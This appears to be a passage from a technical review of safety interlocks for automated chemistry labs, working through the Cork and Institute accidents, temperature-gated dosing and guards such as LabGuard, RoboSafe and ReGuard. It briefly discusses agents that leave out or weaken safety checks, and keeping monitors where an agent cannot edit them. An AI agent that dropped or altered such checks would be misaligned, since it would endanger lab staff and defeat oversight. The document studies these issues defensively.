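When the operators at Cork added DECC, the vessel was at the "PNO loaded" stage, which allows only acetone. At Institute the vessel was at "Empty", which allows only clean solvent. Both machines would have blocked the dangerous command, and neither needs a model of reaction rates or heat release. This makes them much easier to build than an accumulation estimate, although someone who knows the chemistry has to write the stages for each recipe. LabGuard, covered later, compiles sequence rules from written laboratory rules.

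The condition for adding DECC has to refer to the quantity of acetone now in the vessel. If it required only that acetone had been added earlier, the 100-litre rinse at Cork could have satisfied it, even though the rinse had gone to waste.

At Institute, the waste itself eventually met several of the conditions. By 6:14 p.m. it had brought the level to 30%, and the pump then circulated it. At about 10:20 p.m. the runaway reaction heated the mixture past 135 °C. A check of only the current level and temperature would therefore have passed minutes before the explosion. The state machine's conditions would still not have been met, because the vessel would have remained at "Empty". It could reach "Hot" only after being filled with solvent and passing a methomyl test.

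A state machine also needs a stage for faults that are discovered too late. The surviving operator at Cork said the operators had realised that the acetone was missing and had seen the temperature rising. They went to the reactor to close valves that protected the glassware above it, as the procedure required. Gakhar and colleagues argue that the operators should have evacuated, because they were unlikely to regain control of the reaction once it had started.

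Software that detected the same omission might go back and add the acetone. In a mixture above 56 °C, some of that acetone would boil and add vapour to a vessel whose pressure was already rising. The fault stage should therefore stop the feed, warn people to stay away, and allow further additions only if someone has shown in advance that they are safe.

### Commands sent and materials received

Both state machines depend on evidence that the material arrived, which a log of commands does not provide. Suppose a laboratory robot runs the Cork recipe at one ten-thousandth of the scale. The software commands a pump to add 102 mL of acetone, but the inlet tube has slipped out of the bottle. The pump draws in air, completes the right number of strokes and reports success, so the log shows 102 mL of acetone in the vessel.

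A stateful shield that relied on this log would calculate the temperature rise and the decomposition limit for a mixture containing acetone, and then allow the DECC. An inspector who read the log afterwards would find every step complete and in order. If the software had never sent the acetone command, the log would have shown that it was missing. Nobody knows why the acetone was missing at Cork, so it is unclear whether a log of commands would have been enough there.

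Corden Pharma required two people to sign for the acetone and the operators to record the approximate volume in the reactor afterwards, which should have been 1,550 to 1,600 litres. But the reactor had no level gauge, so the operators probably judged the volume through a sight glass. The investigators concluded that the checks were either skipped or not done properly. A second signature helps only if the second person checks something that would differ if the acetone were missing, such as the level in the reactor or the storage tank.

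The plant's instruments showed that the acetone was missing. The acetone flowmeter recorded no flow, and the level in the storage tank did not fall. The reactor also had two thermometers, one at the bottom and one higher up. In a normal batch, their readings differed until the acetone covered the upper one, and then they matched. On the night of the accident, the readings differed until just before the runaway. The control system recorded all these measurements, but nothing in the plant made the DECC addition depend on them.

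A hazard study in 2006 had considered what would happen if too little acetone went in, but apparently not what would happen if none did. The plant responded to the study by adding the volume check. Gakhar and colleagues point out that other faults, such as an empty storage tank, a failed pump, a leak or a wrongly connected hose, can also cause a complete omission. The next table shows how some of these faults, and a wrong liquid, would appear in each type of evidence. It applies to a plant with the flowmeter near the storage tank and the reactor on load cells, which the Cork reactor apparently did not have.

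| Fault | Command log | Flowmeter at the tank | Reactor weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sent the command | No acetone | No acetone | No gain |
| The tank was empty or the pump failed | Acetone added | No acetone | No gain |
| The liquid leaked or went to another vessel | Acetone added | Acetone added | No gain |
| The tank held another liquid of similar density | Acetone added | Acetone added | Expected gain |

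Weight is the best single check here because it measures how much liquid reached the vessel. It cannot identify the liquid, so a shield should also check which tank or bottle lost the same amount. If someone filled that bottle with the wrong liquid, both checks would pass, and only a chemical measurement would reveal the mistake.

When the log shows an addition but the weight has not changed, the safe assumption depends on the material, so the shield needs different rules for the solvent and the reactant. It should treat the solvent, acetone, as missing, because the mixture is unsafe without it. It should treat the reactant, DECC, as present until someone has checked, because the load cell may be faulty and a second dose could double the amount in the vessel.

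The Irish Times' *Firm fined for explosion that killed worker* reports that a court heard of an earlier explosion at the Cork company, on 7 March 2008, after someone left acetone out of a mixing process. The investigators' paper does not mention it. If the newspaper is right, the company had a warning seven weeks before the fatal accident that its checks could fail. A safety inspector told the court that either a person checking the procedure or electronic monitoring could have prevented that accident.

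Measurements can also appear to confirm a step that has not happened. At Institute, the control system commanded heating, the instruments indicated steam flow to the heater and the temperature rose. But investigators found the steam valve closed. The Board concluded that the steam reading was false, perhaps because the instrument was badly calibrated, and that the decomposing waste had produced the heat. Thermometers on either side of the heater could have exposed the error, because liquid leaves a working heater hotter than it enters. A good check measures something that the step would change and other likely causes would not.

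The methomyl tests at Institute were more specific than a temperature reading, but the results took more than an hour. The Board considered this too slow to stop operators from overfilling the vessel with methomyl while the feed was open. A permissive that keeps the feed closed until the result arrives avoids this problem. The wait is safe if the vessel holds only clean solvent.

Even a correct confirmation can go out of date. At the end of the Cork reaction, the operators boiled the mixture under reflux. The procedure limited this to 15 minutes but did not warn them to keep the acetone from boiling away. If the condenser failed, the acetone could boil off while the record still showed 1,020 litres in the vessel. A shield would have to keep checking the weight or level for as long as the salt had to stay in solvent.

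## A synthesis robot that pauses addition when the mixture warms

At Cork, the flowmeter and the storage tank both showed that the acetone was missing, but neither could stop the next addition. Chemists at the University of Glasgow have built a robot that can hold back a step in response to a sensor reading. In 2024, Leonov and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that they used the robot to scale up a strongly exothermic oxidation, with live readings controlling the addition. The simplest control of this kind stops the pump when the mixture warms past a set temperature and restarts it when the mixture has cooled. This works well as long as each portion reacts soon after it goes in, but it gives almost no protection when the reaction has not yet started.

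### From a written procedure to a sensor check

The Glasgow platform is the Chemputer, the robot that waited for Grignard reactions to start in the earlier comparison. Its core is a set of pumps and valves that move liquids between bottles and reactors, and chemists attach other equipment and sensors as a synthesis requires. *Autonomous execution of highly reactive chemical transformations in the Schlenkputer* describes a version that removes air from its flasks so it can make compounds that oxygen or moisture would destroy.

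The robot runs programs in a language called XDL. An XDL program lists operations such as adding, heating and stirring without naming particular pumps, and the software maps these operations onto a graph of the hardware. According to *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines*, the software can also simulate the synthesis on a digital representation of the robot.

Many of these programs start as published text. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) describes software that reads procedures from the chemical literature and turns them into code, which a chemist can correct in ordinary language. A typical procedure might call for adding a reagent slowly and keeping the mixture below 30 °C. An experienced chemist would also be suspicious if the flask stayed cold, but written procedures rarely include this warning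 sign. A literal translation into code would therefore contain only the upper limit.

In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2025) explain how an XDL program can react to a sensor. A Measure step compares a reading with a set value and stores the result, true or false, under a name. Any later step can have a condition that refers to that name, and the robot skips the step if the condition is not met. Conditions can be combined, and one example requires a mixture to be red, below 50 °C and between pH 4 and 9. A Repeat step runs a group of steps until an exit condition is met.

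The stored temperature reading doesn't change until the program measures again. If a program measures once and then adds ten portions, it has checked the temperature only before the first. The Measure step therefore has to be inside the loop that adds the portions, and the portions have to be small.

### The pause-and-resume rule

The following program illustrates the logic with invented numbers. It is not the one Leonov and colleagues ran, because their 2024 oxidation predates this description of the language.

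1. Measure the temperature.
2. If it is below 30 °C, add one dose. Otherwise, add nothing.
3. Wait one minute.
4. Return to the first step until ten doses are in.

A bath at 20 °C cools the flask. Each dose would warm the mixture by 10 K if it reacted at once and no heat escaped. The bath halves any temperature excess over 20 °C every four minutes. The example ignores the small mass that each dose adds.

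If each dose reacts and the thermometer responds without delay, the mixture never reaches 40 °C, because the robot adds a dose only below 30 °C and each dose raises the temperature by at most 10 K. This holds even if the bath fails, because the mixture then stays warm, addition stays paused, and no unreacted reagent remains to heat the mixture further.

The rule also adjusts the feed to the size of the vessel, which is useful in a scale-up. A flask of the same shape with ten times the volume has less than half as much wall per litre, so the bath would need nearly nine minutes to remove half the excess heat. With doses scaled up in proportion, the rule would still keep the mixture below 40 °C, but the feed would take 73 minutes instead of 33. If the robot repeated the small flask's dosing times in the larger one, the mixture would reach about 55 °C.

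Temperature-controlled dosing is also used outside Glasgow. Mettler Toledo's *Automated Temperature Controlled Dosing* describes a control box that connects laboratory reactors to sensors and pumps, and advertises it as a way to avoid deviations from the set temperature. The pause-and-resume rule prevents such deviations well, but it limits the amount of unreacted reagent only when the reaction is fast.

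### The same rule in three flasks

The table shows the program running in three flasks. In the first two, every dose reacts at once, but one flask has a fast thermometer and the other has one whose readings are two and a half minutes old. In the third, the reaction has not started. The table gives the mixture's true temperature after each addition, except in the last column, which gives the cooling-failure temperature.

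| Minute | Prompt reaction, quick thermometer | Prompt reaction, late thermometer | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads 20 °C, adds: 30 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 30 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 30 °C |
| 1 | Reads 28 °C, adds: 38 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 38 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 40 °C |
| 2 | Reads 35 °C, pauses | Reads 20 °C, adds: 45 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 50 °C |
| 3 | Reads 33 °C, pauses | Reads 29 °C, adds: 51 °C | Reads 20 °C, adds: 60 °C |
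| 4 | Reads 31 °C, pauses | Reads 37 °C, pauses | Reads 20 °C, adds: 70 °C |
| 5 | Reads 29 °C, adds: 39 °C | Reads 43 °C, pauses | Reads 20 °C, adds: 80 °C |

With the lagging thermometer, four doses go in before the program pauses, and the mixture reaches 51 °C. The mixture can exceed the threshold by the heat of every dose added since the thermometer's current reading was accurate. Here that is up to three doses, so the mixture could in principle approach 60 °C. A slower feed reduces the overshoot, even with the same thermometer, because the pump adds less during the delay.

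The addition also finishes sooner in the flask with the lagging thermometer, taking 26 minutes instead of 33, because a hotter mixture loses heat to the bath faster. Software that optimised the procedure only for speed would therefore select this flask, even though its thermometer is worse.

If no reaction starts during the addition, the program never pauses. All ten doses are in by minute nine, and a reaction that starts then could heat the flask to 120 °C. If the reaction instead starts just after the dose at minute six, when seven doses are in, and releases heat faster than the bath can remove it, the thermometer soon passes 30 °C and the program stops the pump. The seven doses already in the flask can still heat the mixture to nearly 90 °C. No threshold above the bath temperature would have made the program pause earlier, because the mixture did not warm until the reaction started.

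A thermometer stuck at 20 °C would give the same readings as a dormant reaction. If the doses were reacting promptly, the program would still add all ten by minute nine, and the mixture would reach about 72 °C.

A slow reaction can look safer than a fast one because the mixture stays cooler, even though a cooling failure would make it hotter. Suppose the reaction consumes half of the unreacted reagent every five minutes at any temperature. With a quick thermometer, the program adds five doses before it pauses, and the mixture peaks at 36 °C, lower than in the flask with the prompt reaction. But just after the fifth dose, the flask holds enough unreacted reagent to heat the mixture to 67 °C if the bath fails. In the flask with the prompt reaction, the cooling-failure temperature equals the actual temperature, so it stays below 40 °C.

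Restarting the pump is riskier than stopping it. A warm mixture is a good reason to stop, whatever warmed it, but a falling temperature is much weaker evidence that it is safe to restart. The reagent may have reacted, or the reaction may have slowed while reagent remains. The operators at Huddersfield followed a version of this rule by hand, pausing the feed when the batch warmed and resuming it when the batch cooled, and they restarted it when the batch was too cold. A program that restarts the feed below an upper temperature limit also needs a lower limit, below which the feed stays off.

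### Requiring evidence from the previous dose

One more condition would correct most of these failures. The program could record the temperature at each dose and withhold the next dose until the reading has risen by at least 4 K. It would then add only one dose to the dormant flask, leaving a cooling-failure temperature of 30 °C. It would also stop after one dose if the thermometer were stuck. This condition checks whether the last dose reacted, whereas the initiation deadline described for the Grignard reaction limits how long the program waits for signs of a reaction.

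The condition also corrects for the slow thermometer, because the program cannot detect a temperature rise until the delay has passed. The robot would add the second dose at minute three instead of minute one. The mixture would peak at about 36 °C, and the feed would take 51 minutes. With a quick thermometer and a prompt reaction, the condition would never delay a dose.

It would cause a false alarm with the slow reaction, stopping a healthy batch after one dose. A single dose warms the mixture by only about 3.3 K, because the bath removes much of the heat while the rest of the dose is still reacting. Lowering the required rise to 3 K would only postpone the stop until the second dose. That dose would go in at about 23 °C, while the mixture was still warm from the first, and would warm it by just 2.9 K, to about 26 °C. Heat from mixing alone would more easily meet a still lower requirement.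 For slow reactions, a running total of the heat released is better evidence than the height of a temperature peak.

In Gahler and colleagues' published example, the Measure step compares a reading with a fixed value, not with an earlier reading. A program limited to fixed values could still apply the condition by letting the mixture cool to 22 °C before each dose and then waiting for a reading above 26 °C. The feed would then take about 100 minutes instead of 33, so if the language can't store earlier readings, that feature would be worth adding.

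The language is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Gahler and colleagues show that XDL with conditions is Turing complete, so it can in principle express any calculation that a computer can carry out. An XDL program could therefore keep a running estimate of unreacted reagent and apply the cap on the cooling-failure temperature, but someone would have to supply the data and write the check.

If an agent writes the program, it also matters where the check is written. An agent that leaves out a Measure step, or sets the threshold at 80 °C instead of 30 °C, produces a valid program with no useful protection. A laboratory could require a condition on every addition of a hazardous reagent, but it would still have to verify that the condition suits the reaction. It is safer to keep the check in separate software that the agent cannot edit and that supervises the pump regardless of the program's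 commands.

### Physical demonstrations since 2024

Gahler and colleagues tested their conditional steps on a physical Chemputer with three pumps, five valves, a camera and rows of vials. The camera read the colours of the solutions, and the program used the results to decide which liquid to move next. The robot added two binary numbers, 5 and 3, and ran a standard test program from computer science. The experiments show that the robot can repeatedly measure, store an answer and choose a step without losing its place in the program. They provide no evidence about thermal control, because a reacting mixture keeps changing while the robot takes a measurement, whereas the coloured solutions stay the same.

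Other work on the platform could help with the dormant flask. *Utilizing Similarity Measures to Map Chemical Reactivity* proposes comparing a spectrum taken before a reaction starts with later spectra. The more they differ, the more the mixture has changed, and no particular signal has to be chosen in advance. For dosing, the program would have to take a new reference just after each addition, because the added reagent also changes the spectrum. If later spectra still matched that reference, the dose had probably not reacted, even if the temperature gave no indication either way. A difference would be harder to interpret, because a side reaction can also change the spectrum.

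*Chemputer and chemputation* treats chemical synthesis as a form of computation. The Cronin Group, which built the Chemputer, says the framework formally includes detecting and correcting errors during the reaction and purification, and presents this as necessary for making stable compounds that chemists can isolate. Preventing a runaway reaction is a different aim. A program could correct a low yield by extending the reaction or adding reagent, but adding reagent to a dormant flask would make the hazard worse.

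*A flexible and affordable self-driving laboratory for automated reaction optimization* (Pilon, Savino and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost and complexity that keep many chemists from using such equipment. Cheaper equipment would let more laboratories use live feedback, but settings would not automatically transfer between them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* observes that deployment remains specific to the chemistry and takes substantial engineering beyond automating the written protocol. In the invented example, the safe dose size depends on the heat of reaction, the bath and the thermometer's delay, so a threshold copied from another set-up may be wrong.

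Laboratories may also be tempted to remove the feedback once a procedure works. *Reaction Kinetics using a Chemputable Framework for Data Collection and Analysis* describes how runs guided by live measurements can lead to fixed protocols, which other chemists can use without the external analysers. A fixed protocol is useful for a reaction that behaves the same way every time, but not for one that sometimes starts late. If the robot reused the dosing times from the flask that reacted promptly, it would add all ten doses within 33 minutes to a flask where the reaction had not started. The laboratory could reuse the measured amounts and temperatures but still control the pump with a thermometer and the check on the previous dose. Predictive controllers, covered later, also estimate the heat the next dose will release before the reagent enters the vessel.

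## LabGuard: a rule monitor with a record of vessel contents

The Chemputer's sensor checks are part of the program that runs the synthesis, so an agent that writes the program can leave them out. LabGuard is separate software that checks each action a laboratory robot's controller proposes. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software turns safety rules written in ordinary English into these checks. The software is a stateful shield because it keeps a record of what each container holds and consults it before the robot acts. This record lets it keep incompatible chemicals apart, but doesn't include how much of a reagent has reacted.

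### From a sentence to a blocked transfer

Laboratories usually write their safety rules for people, in manuals, procedures and hazard statements. LabGuard translates each rule into six fields that software can use. One published example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, which releases a toxic gas.

| Field | Value for this rule |
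|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A small language model fills in the fields. Yang, Ji and colleagues reworded 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, chemical references and their own experts to produce 812 labelled examples, then trained and tested the model on different parts of that set. A compiler validates the fields, looks up the substances in a register and selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint. The language model is not used once the robot is running, so an agent cannot persuade it to let a rule be broken.

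Suppose a beaker contains bleach and the controller proposes to pour hydrochloric acid into it. LabGuard finds that the rule covers pouring, looks up the beaker's contents and checks whether either chemical is on the other's list of incompatible substances. It finds a match and blocks the pour before the arm moves. If the beaker had contained water, LabGuard would have allowed the pour and added the acid to the beaker's record. It would then block a later command to pour bleach into the same beaker, even though that command doesn't mention acid.

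The record holds each container's substances, volume, temperature and capacity, as well as the robot's position and motion. LabGuard can therefore check for overflow, excessive temperature and skipped steps in addition to incompatible mixtures.

Yang, Ji and colleagues call the compatibility lookup "intentionally simple" and note that it does not simulate reactions. It treats any pair missing from the lists as compatible, so an incomplete register allows dangerous mixtures. It also ignores quantities, so a register that allows combining halide with magnesium for a Grignard preparation allows any amount of halide.

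LabGuard updates a container's record when a proposed action passes the checks. This is a reasonable way to track the contents in a simulator, but on a real bench a balance or another instrument would need to confirm the record, as in the small-scale version of the Cork recipe.

### The replay test

To test the monitors, Yang, Ji and colleagues wrote 30 safe scenarios and 70 unsafe ones, which covered seven categories of hazard. They replayed the scenarios with monitors built from different translations of the rules, including error-free translations by human annotators.

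| Source of the monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught | Unsafe scenarios missed | False alarms on safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitors | 7 | 63 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 36 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 29 | 7 |
| Error-free translations | 54 | 16 | 4 |

The replay scored outcomes, which is probably why it counted seven unsafe scenarios as caught even with no monitors. A version that combined the language model with text matching for chemical names also caught 41.

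The trained system missed 29 unsafe scenarios. With error-free translations, LabGuard would have caught 13 of them. It had no suitable check for the other 16, so every version missed them. A better language model could therefore raise the catch rate from 59% to at most 77%. It would not remove all the false alarms, because LabGuard still raised four across 30 safe scenarios with error-free translations.

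A large drop in translation accuracy also had little effect on how many unsafe scenarios LabGuard caught. When the researchers tested the combined version on rules from a type of source it had not seen in training, its score for reproducing each rule's condition fell from 87.5 to 20.4 out of 100, but the share of unsafe scenarios it caught fell only from 58.6% to 58.2%. Yang, Ji and colleagues think this is because the main task is identifying which actions a rule covers. Once LabGuard activates the right check, the register supplies many of the details.

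This probably would not hold for a limit on unreacted reagent. The register can show that bleach and acid are incompatible, but the safe amount of halide depends on the recipe, the vessel and the cooling. If a translation changed a limit from 20% to 50%, the right check would run at the right time but still allow a dangerous dose.

### The missing sixteen

Yang, Ji and colleagues report that detecting the 16 missed scenarios requires new types of monitor, such as one that tracks exothermic reactions. Heat release may not explain all 16 misses, but this example shows why better translation cannot solve the problem.

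A chemist would readily understand the rule "Add the next portion of halide only after the last one has reacted." LabGuard has 15 types of constraint, including chemical incompatibility, temperature, container capacity and the order of steps. A step-order rule could require one addition to come before the next, but additions to the dormant vessel would satisfy it. The vessel would also stay below any reasonable temperature limit and have room for another portion.

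None of these versions captures the words "has reacted", because the record has no corresponding value. If a translator, however skilled, drops those words, the resulting monitor is valid but gives no protection against accumulation. If the translator keeps them, the compiler rejects the rule. Rejection is safer, provided the laboratory notices that its robot is running without the rule.

LabGuard would need an entry for the unreacted amount in each vessel and a way to update it between commands, because a reaction continues while the robot is idle. The new check would also need the heat of reaction, the heat capacity of the mixture and a temperature ceiling. A written safety rule rarely contains these figures, so even a perfect translation of the rule would need other data.

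The existing record already holds substances and volumes, so it could support a cruder check that adds up all the halide put into the vessel and treats it as unreacted. In the earlier example with twelve doses, this check would block the third dose in both the working vessel and the dormant one, so a normal batch could never finish. To let the working vessel continue, LabGuard would need evidence that each dose had reacted, such as a pulse of heat or a falling infrared signal.

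This type of monitor could cover some of the earlier accidents. A step-order rule, like the permissive described for the Cork accident, could require acetone in the reactor before the DECC is added. A temperature rule could keep the feed at Huddersfield closed below 30 °C. LabGuard already records the quantities that both rules need.

### Tests in a simulated laboratory

Yang, Ji and colleagues also ran LabGuard with a robot controller in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. The tasks included pouring, stirring, heating a liquid and cleaning a beaker. LabGuard intervened in less than 0.5% of control steps, and the robot completed slightly more tasks than without it. The largest improvement was in heating a liquid, where the success rate rose from 33% to 47%, but results varied by more than 10 percentage points between runs.

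These runs show that the checks did not interfere with the robot's work. They are weaker evidence of safety, because LabGuard itself logged the violations, so a hazard that its monitors could not detect would not have appeared in the log.

For a separate pouring test, the researchers scored violations independently of the running safety software. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. Most of the improvement came from a module that limits the movement of the robot's arm. Used alone, it reduced violations to 0.9 and raised success to 30%. For each joint, the module calculates

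h = maximum angle − present angle − safety margin

and steers the arm away from the limit as h shrinks. This resembles a control barrier function, although Yang, Ji and colleagues do not claim its formal guarantees. The function concerns joint angles and has no connection with the temperature or contents of a vessel.

LabGuard also calculates a risk score, mainly for its logs. Speed and proximity each contribute 25%, chemical hazard 30% and uncertainty 20%. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a vessel with the highest possible chemical hazard scores only 0.3 when the arm is still, nothing is nearby and the readings are certain. A runaway reaction can develop under those conditions, so the score is unsuitable as a thermal alarm.

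According to the abstract, LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% was measured with monitors translated by an untrained version of the language model, not with an unprotected robot, so the reduction shows the benefit of better translation. Yang, Ji and colleagues state that none of their results establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and instruments drift out of calibration.

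### Devices, steps and reaction progress

*LabEvolver* describes a system that has run on a physical robot. The system keeps a record of the arm and gripper, the objects on the bench, and readings from a camera, a balance and a water-quality meter. Before each action, its safety gate checks that the command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible to carry out.

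The balance gives LabEvolver better evidence of what a vessel contains than a list of approved commands would. In one set of tests, the robot poured 10 to 40 g of water, sugar solution or olive oil, and 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 g of the target. An inexpensive weight check like this could have exposed the missing acetone in the small-scale Cork example.

LabEvolver comes closest to tracking a reaction when it adjusts the pH of a solution. It adds acid or base, measures the pH and decides what to add next. Acids and bases usually neutralise each other as soon as they mix, so the reading shows the effect of the last addition. If a reaction started late, the reading might not change, and the agent could conclude that it had added too little and add another dose before the first had reacted.

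The system also learns from earlier runs. For example, it can store the advice that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 g of acid before the next measurement. With three language models, this memory reduced the average number of additions to 2.3, from 5.7 for a standard agent without memory. Reaching the same target with fewer additions probably means larger portions and fewer measurements. This saves time when adjusting pH, but in a strongly exothermic reaction, larger portions would increase the amount that could react at once.

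The researchers also counted how often the gate blocked an action. Adding memory to the system reduced the average from 6 blocks to 0.7, so the agent proposed fewer actions that broke the gate's rules. The count doesn't measure hazards outside those rules, and an agent could fill a dormant vessel and finish with no blocks. *LabEvolver* acknowledges that its reliance on human-written rules may limit it when a new kind of failure occurs.

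The Michigan battery laboratory keeps a more detailed record of its devices. According to *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, the laboratory's software distinguishes failures that a device reports, such as a lost connection, from hidden ones, such as a sensor drifting out of calibration. After a reported failure, the software compares its log with the recorded state of the laboratory before deciding whether to retry. This comparison is useful for dosing because a pump may have delivered half a dose before the connection failed.

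The software can also pause a workflow, change the order of tasks or move a task to another device. These responses are sensible when a measuring instrument is busy, but riskier when a vessel contains unreacted reagent, because the reaction can continue while the workflow is paused. The published test measured the electrical conductivity of lithium sulphate solutions at six concentrations, so the software did not have to manage a reaction.

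*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes similar protection for a robotic chemistry platform. The software refuses to start until a technician has completed the setup, and it calls for a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row. If the program crashes during an experiment, it restarts in an error state instead of assuming the experiment can continue. That would help with the handover problem in the French Grignard accident. However, all these faults involve equipment or software, so a dose that enters the vessel correctly but fails to react would not count as one.

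The table compares what the four systems track.

| System | Equipment | Progress through the procedure | Contents | Reaction progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabGuard | Robot position and motion | Order of steps | Substance, volume and temperature | Not tracked |
| LabEvolver | Arm, gripper and instruments | Stage of the experiment | Mass and pH | Only as far as pH reveals it |
| Experiment-as-Code | Status, settings and calibration | Dependencies between steps | Not in the published example | Not in the published example |
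| La Agente Óptima | Setup and device faults | Phase of the campaign | Presence of vials | Not among the published guards |

*AgentChemist* (2026) identifies this gap, criticising traditional automation for following rigid schedules without monitoring reactions, and proposes live monitoring. It also treats an experiment as a state machine, like the ones sketched for Cork and Institute. The combination could work well for dosing, as long as the state machine cannot enter the next stage until the measurement shows that the last dose has reacted. If the measurement only goes into a log, it offers no more protection than the flowmeter at Cork.

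### Checking the history of actions

A designer might try to avoid listing every chemical quantity by giving the monitor the agent's complete action history. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for household robots that uses such a history. A vision-language model, which interprets both pictures and text, writes short conditions in code, and ordinary software tests them before each action.

Some conditions concern the present scene. For example, turning on a microwave is safe if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork. Other conditions concern the order and timing of actions, and RoboSafe expresses these in three forms.

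| Form | Household example | Possible use in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite | Remove the fork before turning on the microwave | Add solvent before the reactant |
| Obligation | Turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on | Confirm that the reaction has started within a set time |
| Adjacency | Follow one action immediately with another | Measure immediately after each dose |

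If the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and lets the task continue. The tests used three types of agent in a simulated home. Some tests gave the agent harmful instructions, while others gave it long tasks in which it had to take precautions at the right time. The table gives averages for the three agents.

| Result | No guard | RoboSafe |
|---|---|---|
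| Harmful instructions carried out | 84% | 5% |
| Long tasks with a safe plan | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks completed safely | 8% | 32% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 96% | 89% |

RoboSafe was much better at stopping a single harmful action than at managing a sequence. It more than tripled the share of long tasks with a safe plan, but nearly two thirds still had no safe plan. In tests of two dangerous movements on a small physical arm, RoboSafe stopped the arm in both cases, but neither hazard developed over several steps.

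A history of actions alone cannot distinguish the dormant vessel from the working one, because both received the same commands. A camera might not help, because the two liquids can look the same. The history has to include measurements taken after each dose, and the monitor has to interpret them correctly.

RoboSafe also measures its deadlines in steps, which suits a robot whose steps take a few seconds each. But a laboratory agent's next step may be a one-second valve movement or an overnight wait, so a chemical deadline has to use elapsed time.

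RoboSafe automatically inserts missing steps. This feature would need the restriction proposed for Cork, because adding acetone late could make a hot mixture more dangerous.

### Learning which states lead to failure

*From Refusal to Recovery*, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), takes a different approach. Its guard, ReGuard, learns from simulated experience which actions will eventually lead to failure, including those that look harmless when the agent takes them. It also learns what to do instead.

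The method starts with a margin, ℓ, which measures how far the present state is from failure. The value of a state, V, is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the agent acts as safely as possible:

V = max over all policies of [min over time of ℓ]

If V is negative, every policy, or way of choosing actions, eventually leads to failure, so the state is unrecoverable. The earlier mixture, at 60 °C with a limit of 100 °C, has a present margin of 40 degrees. If it will reach 115 °C even with the best available response, V is −15 degrees. A fixed temperature limit checks only the present margin, whereas ReGuard estimates V.

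ReGuard estimates the value of each action the agent proposes, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. If the estimate is positive, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from its own recovery policy.

In one online shopping test, the agent had to bring the cost of a cart below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. In a published example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but after the third, the agent had only two removals left. Even removing the two most expensive items would leave a total of $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the target, although it still had permitted actions available.

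A reagent feed can fail in the same way when each dose is permitted but one makes recovery impossible. But the shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task.

Pandya and colleagues ran a larger test in which an agent used written descriptions of the road to steer a simulated car around obstacles. When ReGuard controlled the car itself, it reached the goal safely in 77% of attempts. A comparison policy that knew the car's exact position succeeded in 85%. GPT-5, a 2025 model run with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 40%.

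ReGuard recognised only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. It classified the other 44% as actions from which the car could still recover. A chemical shield with this weakness would often allow a dose after which stopping the pump and cooling the vessel could no longer prevent a runaway reaction.

Another comparison shows why detection and recovery have to work together. The researchers trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate collision. Adding a good recovery policy did not increase the success rate much, because the monitor often warned too late for the car to turn. A high-temperature alarm on a reactor can come too late for the same reason.

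In another test, the guard could only advise a simulated driver. When the driver followed advice only if it seemed urgent, the guard raised the success rate from 26% to 42%, but the car still crashed or left the road in 57% of attempts. A laboratory shield that can only send messages to a chemist may be similarly limited. It has to send them early enough for the chemist to respond, as the long delay in restoring stirring at Iwakuni showed.

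None of the RoboSafe or ReGuard tests involved a chemical reaction. Applying ReGuard to one would require a simulator that reliably predicts when an experiment will fail, a requirement that Pandya and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. A laboratory cannot safely produce thousands of runaway reactions as training examples, and simulations of them would depend on the same uncertain reaction rates that make the start of a Grignard reaction hard to predict.

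The guard also has to handle uncertainty about the present state. Pandya and colleagues note in a footnote that the same observations may fit several real states, and that a strict guard should then ensure that none of them leads to failure. For simplicity, their main formulation uses a single best estimate. If a reaction usually starts promptly, the best estimate after a dose may be that the reagent has reacted, even when no measurement confirms it. A strict guard would treat the vessel as dormant until a measurement ruled that out. Its training simulations would also have to include late starts, stalled reactions and failed cooling, because a guard trained only on prompt reactions would not learn to stop dosing.

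## Safe-SDL: simulating a command before it is executed

ReGuard learns from simulations that its designers run in advance. A laboratory can also simulate each command just before the equipment carries it out, starting from the present contents of the vessel. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal that researchers at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and other Chinese institutions published in February, combines such a simulation with control barrier functions, which limit the equipment while a command runs. (SDL stands for self-driving laboratory.)

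In principle, Safe-SDL's simulation comes closer than LabGuard or the Chemputer's sensor checks to the lookahead that a dosing command needs. However, there is very little evidence that it has prevented a runaway reaction, and the barrier function it gives for a reactor does not limit dosing. A barrier on the temperature the reaction mixture would reach if cooling failed would limit dosing without needing a model of how fast the reaction runs.

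### Six phases for one dose

The framework treats each physical operation like a database transaction, which either completes fully or leaves the record unchanged. The table shows the six phases for an agent's request for a 50 mL dose.

| Phase | What the software does | Applied to the dose |
|---|---|---|
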